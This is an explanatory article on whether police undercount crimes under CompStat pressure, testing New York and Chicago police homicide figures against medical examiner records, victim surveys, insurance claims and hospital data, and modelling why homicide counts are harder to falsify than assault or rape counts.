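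The medical examiner is close to being an independent recorder, one that counts the same events as the police and gains nothing from a low or high figure. No police commander can order the examiner to change a death certificate. A commander who wanted to keep a killing out of the count would have to mislead the examiner or leave a police record that contradicted the certificate. In New York, a precinct commander might not control the police record either. Zimring wrote in *How New York City Beat Crime*, published in Scientific American, that a citywide police office, not the precinct, reports killings committed during robberies.

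The medical record is least trustworthy when police caused the death. The Center for Policing Equity studied ten years of deaths that followed chokeholds, tasers, restraint and other force without firearms. Officials had classified only 29% of them as homicides, although the medical examiners' national association suggests that classification for deaths from police restraint. In 2024 PBS published an Associated Press-led investigation that found inconsistent rulings and conflicts of interest in such cases.

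New York's health department has also missed deaths of this kind. Hot Air's *Undercounting those killed by the NYPD* (2020) reposted an account of a draft report in which the department identified 105 people killed by police or police activity between 2010 and 2015. The department had published a figure of 46. Most of these deaths probably wouldn't have belonged in the murder count, so the error is weak evidence about ordinary killings, but it shows that health officials can miss more than half the deaths in a category.

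### Why two honest totals differ

The medical definition of homicide is broader than the police one. USAFacts' *Analyst notes* explains that the national health figures include all homicides, while the FBI's murder figure includes only criminal ones. If the man at the bus stop had killed the robber in self-defence, the medical examiner would have recorded a homicide, but police would probably have called it justifiable and left it out of the murder count. Health figures also count negligent killings as homicides, while the FBI lists them separately from murder. Health figures put killings by police in a separate category, legal intervention.

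Police count a killing where it happened, while national health figures usually count it where the victim lived. The New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Summary of Vital Statistics 2010* lists 551 homicide deaths in the city that year, and 33 of the victims lived elsewhere. National figures based on residence would leave those 33 out of New York's total and add any New Yorkers killed outside the city.

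Counting incidents instead of victims, as Chicago did with assaults, can also lower a homicide total. A profile of New York City's 536 murder victims in 2010 mentions two arson fires that killed a total of nine people, which would count as two homicides if the city counted incidents.

A death can also move from one year's total to another's, because someone shot in December may die in January or years later, and agencies disagree about which year to count the killing in. Most such deaths make little difference to the total, but a single large attack can change it greatly. New York's health department reported 670 homicides for 2001, leaving out the deaths at the World Trade Center. Including them would have made the figure about five times as high.

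Two homicide counts can differ without either being dishonest. For 2025, Washington's police reported 126 homicides and the FBI's database showed 116, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General considered both correct under their own rules. The police use the city's legal definitions, count incidents and date them by when they were reported, while the FBI uses federal definitions, counts victims and dates crimes by when they occurred. The FBI also includes reports from other agencies in the city, such as the transit police.

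The inspector general didn't say which differences accounted for the gap of ten deaths, or 8%. Counting victims and adding other agencies should have made the FBI's figure higher, so definitions and dates are the likelier explanation. For example, if someone shot in 2023 died in 2025, the two systems could put the killing in different years. The police department published the higher number, so the gap is hardly evidence that the department was hiding killings.

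### What a correlation of .999 shows

Zimring compared the police and health authorities' homicide figures for New York over the 19 years in which the police reported an 82% decline. He called the agreement almost perfect, with a correlation of .999. Gotham Gazette (2004), a New York news site, had also found that the vital statistics matched the fall in murders.

A correlation measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship. If police left out exactly 20% of murders every year, their figures would still have a perfect correlation of 1 with the true figures, so a correlation cannot reveal a constant undercount.

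Drift is more worrying because it distorts the trend, and the correlation is poor at detecting that too. Suppose the true number of murders falls in a straight line from 2,200 to 500 over 19 years. Police count every murder in the first year, but the share they leave out grows steadily to 20% by the last. Halfway through, they record 1,215 of 1,350 murders, an undercount of 10%. In the last year, they record 400 of 500.

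In this invented example, police hid a fifth of the final year's murders and reported a fall of 82% when the real fall was 77%. The correlation between the true and police figures is still about .9987, which rounds to .999, because both series drop so steeply that the growing gap between them is small beside the overall decline.

Zimring's result is therefore good evidence that the police didn't invent most of the fall in murder, or hide large, irregular numbers of murders from year to year, but it can't rule out the slow drift that CompStat encourages. Dividing one count by the other is a better test, because drift would make the ratio fall steadily.

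### New York's counts, side by side

The table compares yearly averages. The health figures come from the New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene. The police figures come from *Total Homicides and Unsolved Homicides by Year* (Horn, 2004), a list compiled mainly from police reports for a book on unsolved murders and later extended to 2010. The last column gives deaths whose intent the health department classed as undetermined.

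| Period | Health homicides | Police homicides | Police as share of health | Undetermined deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1981–1985 | 1,763 | 1,598 | 90.6% | 696 |
| 1986–1990 | 1,902 | 1,860 | 97.8% | 504 |
| 1991–1995 | 1,815 | 1,767 | 97.3% | 161 |
| 1996–2000 | 778 | 744 | 95.7% | 151 |
| 2001–2005 | 624 | 587 | 94.1% | 232 |
| 2006–2010 | 549 | 524 | 95.5% | 212 |

From the late 1980s to the early 2000s, the police count fell by almost four percentage points as a share of the health count, even though the gap between the two shrank. The gap was 42 deaths a year in 1986–1990, 37 in 2001–2005 and 25 in 2006–2010. Horn attributes it to lawful killings, which the medical examiner includes and the police leave out. If those killings declined more slowly than murders, the police share would fall even if police hid nothing. Police hiding more killings would also lower the share, but that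 is a less ordinary explanation.

Killings by officers probably explain less of the gap than Horn suggests. The health department's homicide row covers assaults, and legal intervention is a separate category, so a killing by police should appear in that row only if someone classified it wrongly. Self-defence, negligence and differences in timing probably account for more of it.

The largest gap in the table came before CompStat, in the early 1980s, when the health department counted 165 more homicides a year than the police did. The reason isn't clear, though Horn warns that the police figures become less reliable the further back they go. Since a gap that large arose without CompStat, it is hard to blame CompStat for the much smaller gaps that followed.

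Single years vary more than the averages. Between 2001 and 2010, the police count ranged from 90.7% of the health count in 2003 to 97.3% in 2010. The percentage did not decline steadily over the decade.

Between 1986–1990 and 2006–2010, homicides fell by 71.8% in the police figures and 71.1% in the health figures. So even if police hiding killings caused all the change in the ratio between the two counts, it exaggerated the fall by less than one percentage point.

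Revisions to the police figures for whole years have also been small. Horn's list gives 2,245 homicides for 1990 and 642 for 2001, while the department later published 2,262 and 649. For 2025, Vital City's *New York City's Crime Puzzle* gives 305 murders, while the department's annual table lists 309. Monthly counts can change much more, as the count for February 2025 did.

Before 1963, New York police didn't count a homicide until they had solved it, according to *New York on Track for Fewest Homicides on Record* (Baker, 2009). That rule might have kept many killings out of the count, yet between 1956 and 1960 the police figures averaged 353 a year, 96% of the health figures' average of 366. Either police solved nearly all the killings and counted them promptly, or somebody later added the missing ones to the totals on Horn's list.

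Nationally, the health count is consistently higher than the FBI's, but the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that the two show similar trends. In some states, police report more homicides than health authorities do, and the ratio within a state can change over time. The national comparison is a weaker test for hidden killings than the New York one, because the FBI's detailed homicide file omits killings for which police never sent forms and those in places under federal jurisdiction, such as military bases.

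### Ten deaths in Chicago

The strongest evidence that American police have kept killings out of a homicide count comes from an investigation published by Chicago magazine in 2014. Chicago had recorded 507 murders in 2012, more than any other city in the country. Its police superintendent, Garry McCarthy, had come from New York and relied heavily on CompStat. Police officers told the magazine that he wanted fewer murders in 2013 than the 435 recorded in 2011, and later hoped for fewer than 400. The department reported 414 murders for 2013.

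In July 2013 police found the body of Tiara Groves, who was 20, in an empty warehouse. She was naked and gagged, and there was wire around her hand and the armrests of a nearby chair. Her body had decomposed too much for the pathologist to establish exactly what had killed her, but in October the medical examiner's office ruled the death a homicide "by unspecified means". On 18 December a police lieutenant changed the case from a homicide to a noncriminal death investigation, citing the medical examiner's inability to determine a cause of death.

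This reason confuses the cause of death with its manner. The pathologist had concluded that someone killed Groves, but didn't know how. Such a conclusion can be reasonable. Baden gave the example of skeletal remains that show no cause of death but whose circumstances make it clear that someone killed the person. The lieutenant made the change 13 days before the end of the year, which also looks suspicious but doesn't prove why he or she made it.

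The magazine identified ten people, including Groves, whose deaths it thought police should have counted as homicides. In at least four other cases, the medical record again disagreed with the police:

- Michelle Manalansan's death certificate said homicide by blunt trauma. Police had found her body wrapped in a blanket in a bag of rubbish, but recorded a noncriminal death.
- Millicent Brown-Johnson and her eight-year-old son died in a fire that investigators considered arson. The medical examiner ruled both deaths homicides, but police counted neither.
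- Patrick Walker seemed to have died in a car crash until an autopsy found a bullet wound in his temple. His certificate recorded a homicide, but four months later the police record still listed a death investigation.

Anyone who matched death certificates with police cases by name could have found these five deaths. The magazine also described two that such a check would miss. Maurice Harris died six days after several men beat him with a metal pipe. A pathologist attributed his death to a blood clot in the lung, diabetes and drug abuse, and ruled it natural. After the magazine asked for the case records, the office changed its ruling to undetermined, citing medical files it said it had just received. Another victim, whom the magazine called Tiffany Jones, collapsed after a fight with a relative. The pathologist found that an unrelated blood clot had killed her.

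Those two rulings may have been correct. The magazine found no evidence that the medical examiner's office had deliberately helped police keep the count down, and the chief medical examiner said nobody had pressed him. But the county had recently replaced his lifetime tenure with a five-year term and made him easier to dismiss, which left the office more exposed to political pressure.

The records could disagree because the FBI told police to classify homicides based on their own investigation, not a medical examiner's decision. The magazine argued that this guidance allowed police to count Jones's death despite the pathologist's finding. But the same guidance also lets police leave out a death that a medical examiner has called a homicide.

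### How much did Chicago's total change?

The magazine also objected to two counting rules. Police left out four killings on expressways patrolled by the state police, though longtime officers said the department used to count such killings. They also removed from the count four people who died in 2013 from injuries suffered in earlier years.

A police spokesman, Adam Collins, replied that Illinois required departments to count such delayed deaths in the year of the injury and that Chicago had been getting this wrong for years. The state official responsible for the figures confirmed the rule. An FBI spokesman said that federal guidelines used the year of death and hadn't changed. The department applied the state rule selectively. It removed seven deaths from its 2012 total, five of them from injuries in 2011, but doesn't seem to have added those five to the 2011 total.

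Adding the ten disputed deaths, the four expressway killings and the four delayed deaths raises the 2013 total from 414 to 432. By the magazine's standard, the police figure was therefore 4.2% too low, or about 2.4% too low if only the ten disputed deaths are added. The fall from 507 murders in 2012 would shrink from 18% to 15%, assuming the 2012 total had no similar omissions. Even the higher count is three below the 435 recorded in 2011.

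The number of missing homicides could have been larger, because Chicago magazine didn't claim to have found every case. Several officers said a panel of senior police delayed classifying deaths to keep them out of the total, but the magazine couldn't establish how many cases the panel had delayed, if any. Most of the magazine's nearly 40 police sources were anonymous. The police files and death certificates are stronger evidence than these interviews. The magazine later published an editor's letter standing by its reporting.

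Leaving out ten deaths could help a superintendent stay below a particular number, but it couldn't produce a long decline. To report a fall like New York's without a real one, Chicago's police would have had to hide hundreds of deaths a year from the medical examiner, who was still certifying several of the deaths they left out as homicides.

### Deaths that remain undetermined

Matching the two records won't reveal a killing that the medical examiner failed to recognise. The most obvious place to look for missed killings is among deaths whose manner was never established. New York's health department listed 192 deaths of undetermined intent in 2008. If all of them had been homicides, the department's homicide count would have been 34% higher.

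City Limits obtained autopsy files on 103 such deaths from that year. About 40% involved blunt injuries, including several falls, 18% were overdoses and 11% were drownings. The magazine's reporter thought few looked like murders. The usual question was whether the death was an accident or a suicide. The reporter was a layman reading partly censored files, but the causes of death support this view, because murderers in American cities mostly use guns and knives, which leave wounds that are much easier to interpret.

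The trend in these deaths is also reassuring. Undetermined deaths fell from 504 a year in 1986–1990 to 161 in 1991–1995, just as the long decline in murder began. They should have risen if officials had produced that decline by leaving killings unclassified. Undetermined deaths were later about 81 a year higher in 2001–2005 than in 1996–2000. Even if all the additional deaths had been homicides, the health count would still have fallen, from 778 to 705 instead of to 624. These comparisons are approximate because of changes in how officials classify deaths.

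The same figures give a rough limit on the possible error. If every undetermined death in both periods had been a homicide, killings in New York would have fallen by 68% between 1986–1990 and 2006–2010, compared with 71% in the health figures. If none of the undetermined deaths in the first period were homicides but all of those in the second were, which is much less plausible, killings would still have fallen by 60%.

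The likely error is much smaller. New York's police count was usually 4% to 6% below the health count after 1995, and lawful killings and other differences in definition explain at least part of the gap. The disputed deaths in Chicago suggest that police may have wrongly left out 2% or 3% of homicides in a bad year, although a complete check might have found more. Neither estimate includes killings that doctors mistook for natural deaths or accidents, or victims whose bodies nobody found.

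## Did the other crimes in New York really fall?

No outside record covers New York's other crimes as death records cover homicide, so researchers have compared the police figures with insurance claims, killings during robberies, a household survey and hospital records. These sources confirm that car theft, robbery and burglary fell steeply, but their results for assault conflict, and there is no good check on the figures for rape and grand larceny. None of the sources is precise enough to show whether police left out a tenth of the crimes in a particular year.

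### Car theft and insurance claims

The number of car thefts per resident recorded by police fell by 94% between 1990 and 2009. Zimring obtained theft claims from two insurance industry data bureaus, and the more complete set showed a fall of just over 90%. Insurers gain nothing from a low police figure. Owners also have a strong reason to make sure police write a report, because they need one to claim on their insurance (Gotham Gazette, *Why Is There A Plunge In Crime?*, 2004).

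A 94% fall in car thefts recorded by police leaves six of every 100, while a 90% fall in insurance claims leaves ten. If both sources covered the same thefts and police had counted them all in 1990, police would have been missing nearly 40% of car thefts by 2009. That seems unlikely when so many owners needed a police report. A simpler explanation is that more owners may have bought theft insurance over those years. Only insured owners can claim, so claims would then have fallen more slowly than thefts. The insurance data are therefore good evidence that about nine tenths of car theft disappeared, but we can't tell from them whether police counted all of what was left.

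### Killings during robberies

For robbery, Zimring looked at killings committed during robberies, which are much harder to hide than muggings. These killings fell by more than the 84% drop in recorded non-fatal robberies. They should have fallen by less if precincts had been hiding a growing share of robberies.

This reasoning holds only if the share of robberies ending in death did not fall. Suppose robbery killings fell by 84%. Robberies also fell by 84% if the same share was fatal throughout, but by only 68% if that share halved. In the second case, police who recorded an 84% fall would have been missing half of robberies by the end.

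The share of robberies that end in a killing may well have fallen somewhat. New York's police were targeting guns in those years, and a robber without a gun is less likely to kill. Surgeons may also have become better at saving the wounded. It's hard to believe these changes halved the death rate, but a smaller drop could hide a moderate undercount of robberies. Police also decide whether a killing happened during a robbery, although a citywide office reports these cases rather than the precinct commander.

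### What New Yorkers told the survey

The US government has run the National Crime Victimization Survey since 1973. It asks people aged 12 or over in a sample of households what crimes they suffered, whether or not they told the police. Langan and Durose, two Justice Department statisticians, obtained the survey's unpublished New York City results for 1980 to 1999 from the Census Bureau. In *The Remarkable Drop in Crime in New York City* (2009), they compared these results with the figures that the city's police had sent to the FBI.

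They relied mainly on correlations, which can miss an undercount that grows slowly, but they also published the yearly rates. The table uses those rates to compare 1991 to 1993, the last three years before CompStat, with 1997 to 1999.

| Offence | Fall in the victim survey | Fall in the police figures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robbery | 57% | 56% |
| Burglary | 59% | 55% |
| Larceny | 43% | 39% |
| Car theft | 62% | 64% |
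| Aggravated assault | 30% | 33% |

If commanders had responded to CompStat by hiding more crime each year, the police figures should have fallen faster than the survey's. The police figures fell by about the same amount or less for robbery, burglary and larceny. They fell slightly faster for car theft and assault, but the survey is far too small to measure differences of two or three points reliably.

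The survey was designed to measure crime in the whole country, and in 1999 it included only 3,937 interviews with New Yorkers. At the robbery rate it found that year, those interviews can have included no more than about two dozen robberies, so the city's estimates can vary a great deal by chance. The estimated number of aggravated assaults jumped from about 15,000 in 1986 to 84,000 in 1987, and actual assaults can't have risen that much.

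Lauritsen and Schaum examined the same survey in a 2005 report for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, *Crime and Victimization in the Three Largest Metropolitan Areas*. Even with New York's suburban counties included and three years averaged at a time, the margin of error was at least four crimes per 1,000 people. New York's police recorded 4.9 robberies per 1,000 residents in 1999. If the police had been leaving out a fifth of robberies, the survey could not have detected it.

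In principle, the survey can directly measure how often police failed to record reported crimes, because it asks victims whether anybody told the police. Langan and Durose compared the number of robberies police recorded with the number victims said the police knew about. Police seemed to have recorded more than three times that number in 1997 and only 70% of it in 1998. Police practice can't have changed that much in a year, so the comparison can't measure the recording gap in a single year.

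The survey is more useful for ruling out another explanation, that recorded crime fell because victims stopped calling the police. On average, New Yorkers said the police learned of 49% of robberies, 55% of household burglaries and 70% of car thefts. None of these shares fell while recorded crime was falling. Reporting of larceny may have declined, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

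### What the survey leaves out

The survey figures end in 1999. Among the retired officers whom Eterno and Silverman surveyed, those who retired after 2001 were much more likely to know of manipulation. If those officers are right, the best independent check on burglary and robbery therefore covers years with less manipulation.

Some offences were never properly checked, even in the 1990s. Langan and Durose had too few interviews to estimate rape, and a household survey misses burglaries of shops and offices. The survey also can't show whether police were moving thefts below the thousand-dollar line, because both larceny columns in the table include thefts of any value. A theft that police undervalued would drop out of New York's index crimes but stay in the larceny figures sent to the FBI. Audits are still the best evidence on whether police undervalued thefts.

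Mac Donald wrote in City Journal that the victim survey and insurance claims tracked the police figures "to a T". She was roughly right about burglary and car theft in the 1990s, but not about assault.

### Assaults and hospital records

How accurate the police figures for assault look depends on the starting year. They look accurate in the table, but between 1988 and 1999 the police rate of aggravated assault fell by 44% and the survey rate by only 16%. Langan and Durose could not explain the difference, and said assault was the only crime whose decline the survey did not confirm.

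Police and survey figures for assault also disagree nationally, so the disagreement in New York doesn't obviously mean that its police hid assaults. New York police also recorded almost two and a half times as many aggravated assaults as residents said they had reported. The survey seems to miss many victims. It doesn't interview tourists, commuters or homeless people, and someone whose partner attacked them may not tell an interviewer while that partner is in the room.

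Hospitals see many of the people the survey misses. Eterno and Silverman have cited hospital records as evidence against the police figures. Hospitals reported 47,779 assault victims in 2006, 90% more than in 1999, while police recorded 19,173 felony assaults that year, 33% fewer than in 1998. Many of the hospital cases could have been misdemeanours, but attacks with a gun or a blade are almost always felonies, and the number of victims of those attacks also rose, from 3,468 to 5,502.

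City health officials replied that better reporting by hospitals might explain part of the increase. Also, if gun and knife attacks had really risen by 59%, killings would probably have risen too, but the health department's own homicide count fell by nearly 30% between the late 1990s and the late 2000s. Better surgery could explain some of that drop, but probably not all of it. Even so, the hospital figures make it hard to accept that serious assaults fell by a third.

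An earlier dispute over hospital records shows how much the choice of years matters. During Mayor Michael Bloomberg's first re-election campaign, The Village Voice's *These Stats Are a Crime* reported that the number of assault victims treated in hospitals or emergency rooms rose 19% between 1997 and 2002, while assaults recorded by police fell 24%. Michael Farrell, a deputy police commissioner, accused the newspaper of choosing its years to get the result it wanted. He said that hospital admissions alone had fallen 45.3% between 1993 and 2002, exactly as much as assaults recorded by police.

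Both sets of figures can be right. Admissions fell sharply until 1999 and then levelled off, while assaults recorded by the police fell by another 15% over the next three years, so a comparison that starts in 1999 shows a growing gap. Measured from 1993, the two declines match, which means admissions must have fallen faster than recorded assaults before 1999.

Admissions are probably the better comparison for felony assault, because seriously injured people are more likely to stay in hospital. They suggest most of the fall in the 1990s was real. The evidence after 1999 is weaker. It fits the newspaper's view that real reductions came first and manipulation grew later, but three years of roughly level admissions aren't enough to establish that.

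### How both sides can be right

A little arithmetic shows that commanders manipulating the figures and crime really falling can both be true. People on each side have often argued as if only one could be.

Suppose the true number of robberies falls from 100 a year to 20 over two decades. Police record all 100 in the first year but hide a fifth of the 20 in the last, so they record 16. The published figures show a fall of 84% when the real fall was 80%. Hiding one robbery in five would be a scandal, but it would add only four percentage points to the recorded fall. Police could not produce most of a fall that large by manipulating the records. To turn a real fall of 60% into a recorded fall of 80%, they would have to hide half of the robberies in the final year.

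Over a single year, much less manipulation is enough to create a false decline. If crime doesn't change but the share of crimes left unrecorded rises from 5% to 8%, recorded crime falls by about 3%, which a commander could present as progress.

Manipulation also matters more as the real decline slows. An 80% fall over twenty years averages 7.7% a year. If police gradually hide more robberies over that period, until a fifth are missing, the recorded fall becomes 8.8% a year, and few people would notice the difference. But if true crime is falling by only 1% a year, hiding robberies at the same pace makes the recorded fall 2.1%, more than double the real one. The 2013 committee of former prosecutors made corrections similar in size to this yearly distortion, between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points, to New York's figures for 2010.

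Zimring's comparisons are strong evidence that New York became much safer, but they are a poor reply to officers who say that commanders changed reports, because the long trend would have looked almost the same either way. The officers' evidence gives little reason to doubt the overall decline, since even widespread manipulation would leave most of it intact. The broader evidence is inconsistent only with the claim that the whole decline was an illusion, though Fuller thought the officers' claims seemed inconsistent with it. Under CompStat, commanders are judged on comparisons over short periods, in which a few missing reports can turn a rise into a fall.

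### New York in 2025 and 2026

Killings and shootings in New York have since fallen to record lows. Police counted 253 murders in the first eleven months of 2026, below the previous low of 264 for the same months of 2017 (El Diario NY, *Nueva York registra mínimos históricos en tiroteos y homicidios, reporta NYPD*, 2026). They counted 584 shootings, down from 653 a year earlier. The seven index crimes together fell by 6.2%.

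The table shows the change for each offence over the first ten months. Most of the figures come from El Diario NY's *NYC registra mínimos históricos de tiroteos y asesinatos en 2026* (2026), and those for felony assault and rape from IBTimes UK's *NYC Sees 939 Fewer People Shot Than in 2021* (2026).

| Offence | Change, January–October 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Murder | −16% |
| Burglary | −14% |
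| Robbery | −12% |
| Car theft | −11% |
| Grand larceny | −6% |
| Felony assault | +1% |
| Rape | +2% |

The rise in rape is hard to interpret. In June 2026 police said that a wider legal definition accounted for 20% of the year's cases and that 32% had happened before 2026, according to CBS News' *Murders and shootings hit record lows in NYC for first 5 months*.

Felony assault is harder to explain. Police recorded about 20 felony assaults for every murder in 1990 and 36 in 2009. In the first ten months of 2026 they recorded 25,422 felony assaults and 230 murders, or about 111 assaults per murder. Growing manipulation would lower this ratio, because it would remove assaults from the count but not murders.

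Recorded felony assaults rose by 78% between 2009 and 2025, and most of that increase is probably real rather than the result of police recording assaults they used to hide. If the true number had stayed the same and police recorded every assault in 2025, they must have missed 44% of them in 2009. The 2013 committee's estimate for that year was 3.6%, so complaints that officers never wrote down would have to be extremely common to make up the difference.

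Researchers and officials disagree about the cause. Police point mainly to domestic incidents and to attacks on police officers and other government workers. In *Historic Declines, Contested Borders*, the introduction to a set of Vital City essays, Chalfin (2026) argues that police have dealt successfully with the few people behind most lethal violence, but not with offences that many more people commit. Robbery, burglary and car theft were still well above their 2019 levels in 2025, which supports his view.

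Chalfin also summarises two of the other essays. Marcos Soler blames policy and management failures under Mayor Eric Adams, and thinks offenders became less afraid of prosecution. John Roman attributes the national fall in crime to federal pandemic money, which paid for teachers, counsellors and others whose work helps prevent violence.

None of the three explanations fully accounts for the 2026 figures. If offenders in general no longer feared prosecution, robbery, burglary and car theft should not have fallen by more than a tenth in ten months. These crimes also have a wider range of offenders than murder does, so Chalfin's distinction no longer separates the crimes that are falling from those that aren't. Roman's explanation fits the falls but doesn't explain why assault is an exception. The police account at least concerns assault, but it identifies which assaults are common without explaining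 why they increased. Domestic violence mostly happens indoors, where patrols have little effect, and Zimring also found that policing made little difference to assault during the earlier decline.

The latest figures may also change, as the department's first counts usually do. In November 2025 it announced 154 major crimes in the subway for October, matching the record low for that month (CBS News, *NYPD touts record-low shootings in first 10 months of 2025*, 2025). A year later it put the October 2025 total at 173, which was 12% higher and no longer matched the record. Over the same year, its count of shootings for the first ten months of 2025 rose only from 596 to 598.

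## Why is a homicide harder to hide than an assault?

New York's count of shootings for 2025 hardly changed when police revised it, unlike the count of subway crimes. Some crimes leave police less room for error than others, and homicide seems to leave very little. There are at least seven possible reasons:

- A body remains after the crime.
- A medical examiner, who doesn't work for the police, has to examine it.
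- Relatives and reporters ask questions.
- Few cases fall on the border between homicide and something less serious.
- There are few enough homicides to check one at a time.
- An officer caught hiding a killing can expect severe punishment.
- Police can learn of a killing without waiting for the victim to report it.

Homicide has all seven features, so homicide figures alone can't show which ones keep the count accurate. Other crimes have only some of the features, which makes them useful comparisons.

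### Bodies, insurers and excuses

The body makes a homicide harder to hide mainly because someone outside the police can examine it and record a different conclusion from theirs. Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, a study of CompStat in large American cities, argues that murder figures are among the hardest to manipulate because police would have to conceal the victims. But Chicago's police reclassified suspicious deaths as noncriminal without concealing any bodies, by changing only their own records.

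Insurance claims largely confirmed New York's police figures for car theft, even though car theft leaves no body and often nothing else at the scene. Reporters rarely ask about it, and there are too many cases for anyone to investigate how police recorded each one. But owners had a reason to insist on a report, and the precinct couldn't edit the insurer's records. A count that depends on victims coming forward can therefore be fairly accurate if they have a strong enough reason to do so.

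An outside record, such as a death certificate, can deter police from undercounting homicides only if someone is likely to compare it with the police files. In Chicago, death certificates contradicted the police files on several killings, but the police total did not change.

Unclear boundaries between crime categories give officers an excuse when they downgrade a crime. Whether an injury is serious enough for a felony assault is partly a matter of judgement, so a supervisor who recorded a misdemeanour can say he honestly thought it was correct. There is much less room for argument over whether someone is dead or a car is missing. Some deaths are still ambiguous, such as unwitnessed falls, and police could most safely leave these out of the homicide count.

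Relatives and reporters can expose a hidden homicide, but often only long after the figures have been published. Homicide counts also lack one check that assault counts have, because only a living victim can complain about how police recorded the crime.

### Rape and shootings

Police can undercount a crime even when it is serious and the numbers are small. There is a lot of evidence that American police undercount rape, although New York recorded only about one rape for every nine car thefts in 2009.

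Yung (2014), in *How to Lie with Rape Statistics*, looked for cities that reported suspiciously few rapes for their number of murders. According to The Nation's *How Did the FBI Miss Over 1 Million Rapes?*, he used murder as the baseline because murder figures are the most reliable and because the two crimes have historically risen and fallen together. He found signs of undercounting in 22% of 210 cities, including New Orleans, Baltimore, St Louis and Philadelphia, where journalists had also found police reluctant to pursue rape cases (The Marshall Project, *Overlooking Rape*, 2014).

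Yung also estimated that nearly 1.2 million rapes were missing from the national figures for 1995 to 2012. The University of Kansas' *More than 1 million rapes unreported in official U.S. crime statistics* (2014) calls this estimate conservative, but the estimate depends heavily on the link between rape and murder. A gang war, for example, could give a city an unusual ratio of rapes to murders, and no complete outside count of rapes exists to check the estimate against. The list of cities is more convincing than the total, since journalists reached similar conclusions about several of them by other means.

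Eckhouse tested whether CompStat makes the problem worse. Police departments tell the FBI how many complaints of each crime they have declared unfounded, so she compared the share of complaints declared unfounded before and after departments adopted CompStat or a similar system. Adoption was associated with a rise of 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points in the share of rape complaints declared unfounded, which averaged 6.8%.

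If better record-keeping had caused the rise, the shares for murder and car theft should have gone up too. The share for car theft rose by half a point at most, and the share for murder fell by 0.6 or 0.7 of a point. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Eckhouse attributes the difference to a common but mistaken belief that people often invent rape allegations, which police can use to justify dismissing a complaint.

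Her comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of why some counts hold up better than others, because the same departments came under the same new pressure over all three crimes. Murder is the most serious of the three and car theft the least, so seriousness can't explain the pattern. But police can also undercount crimes without declaring reports unfounded. If they persuaded car owners not to file a report after a theft, the comparison wouldn't detect it.

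A non-fatal shooting is legally a kind of assault, but it is much harder to hide than most assaults. Someone with a gunshot wound usually needs hospital treatment, and New York law requires hospitals and doctors to report such wounds to the police. If a precinct left out the shooting, its records would contradict the hospital's. Some cities also have microphones that detect gunfire and can alert the police even if nobody calls, but they can't show whether anyone was hit, and they sometimes register other loud noises as shots.

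When a shot misses, it leaves no wound or hospital record, and the right crime category is less clear, as in Washington's dispute over endangerment charges.

The table compares five crimes. Most of the entries are rough judgements, and "assault" here means felony assault without a gun.

| | Homicide | Non-fatal shooting | Car theft | Rape | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence remains | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
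| Outsiders record most cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, if insured | No | No |
| Relatives or reporters ask questions | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Category is usually clear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Few enough to check singly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Severe penalty for hiding one | Yes | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Counted without a victim's report | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
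| Police figures | Close to medical records | Change little when revised | Close to insurance claims | Often too low | Disputed |

Homicide, shootings and car theft share two features that rape and assault lack. People outside the police record most cases, and it is usually clear how to classify them. Both features seem necessary for a count that is hard to manipulate. Small numbers and severe penalties help but are neither sufficient nor necessary, since police record rape badly despite both, and car theft figures are accurate without either. Physical evidence and outside interest also help, mainly by making someone more likely to find a hidden case.

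Five crimes are too few to settle the question. With seven possible reasons, many combinations would fit the table about equally well. The two features that seem necessary always occur together in the table, so one of them might be enough. The evidence for shootings is thin, because a police count that hardly changes when police revise it could still be wrong. The comparison is also somewhat circular. We know that the figures for homicide and car theft are fairly accurate because outsiders keep records of them, so if police counted some other crime perfectly and nobody else recorded it, we would have no way to know.

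### A simple model

A little algebra shows how these reasons combine. Suppose a commander can hide a share m of the cases of some crime. The commander gains b for each hidden case and expects to lose pF, where p is the chance that someone detects it and F is the penalty. Hiding cases also gets harder as the share grows, because the commander can begin with the doubtful ones but must then falsify clearer ones and involve more people. Let this cost be km²/2, where a larger k makes it rise faster. Averaged over all the cases, the commander's net gain is:

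(b − pF)m − km²/2

Hiding slightly more adds b − pF − km to this gain. The gain is largest when that amount reaches zero, at m = (b − pF)/k. If pF is larger than b, the commander does best by hiding nothing.

These numbers are invented. Let k be 100 and F be 200 for both assault and homicide, and suppose that someone detects 1% of hidden assaults and 50% of hidden homicides. The expected penalty is then 2 for an assault and 100 for a homicide. The table shows what happens as b rises with the pressure to report less crime.

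| Gain per hidden case (b) | Assaults hidden | Homicides hidden | Chance of detection that would stop all hiding |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| 40 | 38% | 0% | 20% |
| 120 | 100% | 20% | 60% |

The homicide count stays accurate under pressure that badly distorts the assault count. But once the gain from hiding a killing exceeds 100, the commander starts to hide some killings too.

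Detection has to improve a great deal to offset more pressure. When b rises from 10 to 40, the chance of detecting a hidden assault, p, has to rise from 1% to 16% to keep the hidden share at 8%, and to 20% to stop officers from hiding assaults. Each extra unit of b requires p to rise by 1/F, which is half a percentage point here, to keep the hidden share the same.

When detection is rare, a harsher penalty is a poor substitute for a higher chance of detection. If the chance of detecting a hidden assault stayed at 1%, the penalty would have to rise from 200 to 3,200 to keep the hidden share at 8%. This may be why the seriousness of a crime does so little to keep its count accurate. An outside record directly raises the chance of detection, p. A clear category probably raises both p and the penalty, F, because an officer who recorded a fatal stabbing as an accident could hardly claim it was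 an honest mistake.

The model covers only a single period. A commander under constant pressure would hide the same share every year, so the model produces drift only if the pressure grows. It also assumes that every homicide is equally risky to hide. Someone would almost certainly notice if police left out a shooting death on a busy street, but a decomposed body with no clear cause of death is much safer to reclassify. Even with an average detection rate of 50%, police might therefore be able to hide a few killings at little risk.

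### False records and shifted effort

A commander can also improve the figures without falsifying anything, by moving officers to whatever crimes the department counts. Suppose detectives drop a long fraud investigation to look for car thieves. If fewer cars are stolen as a result, the drop in recorded car theft is accurate. An auditor would find no errors in the reports, but the city might still be worse off with the fraud uninvestigated.

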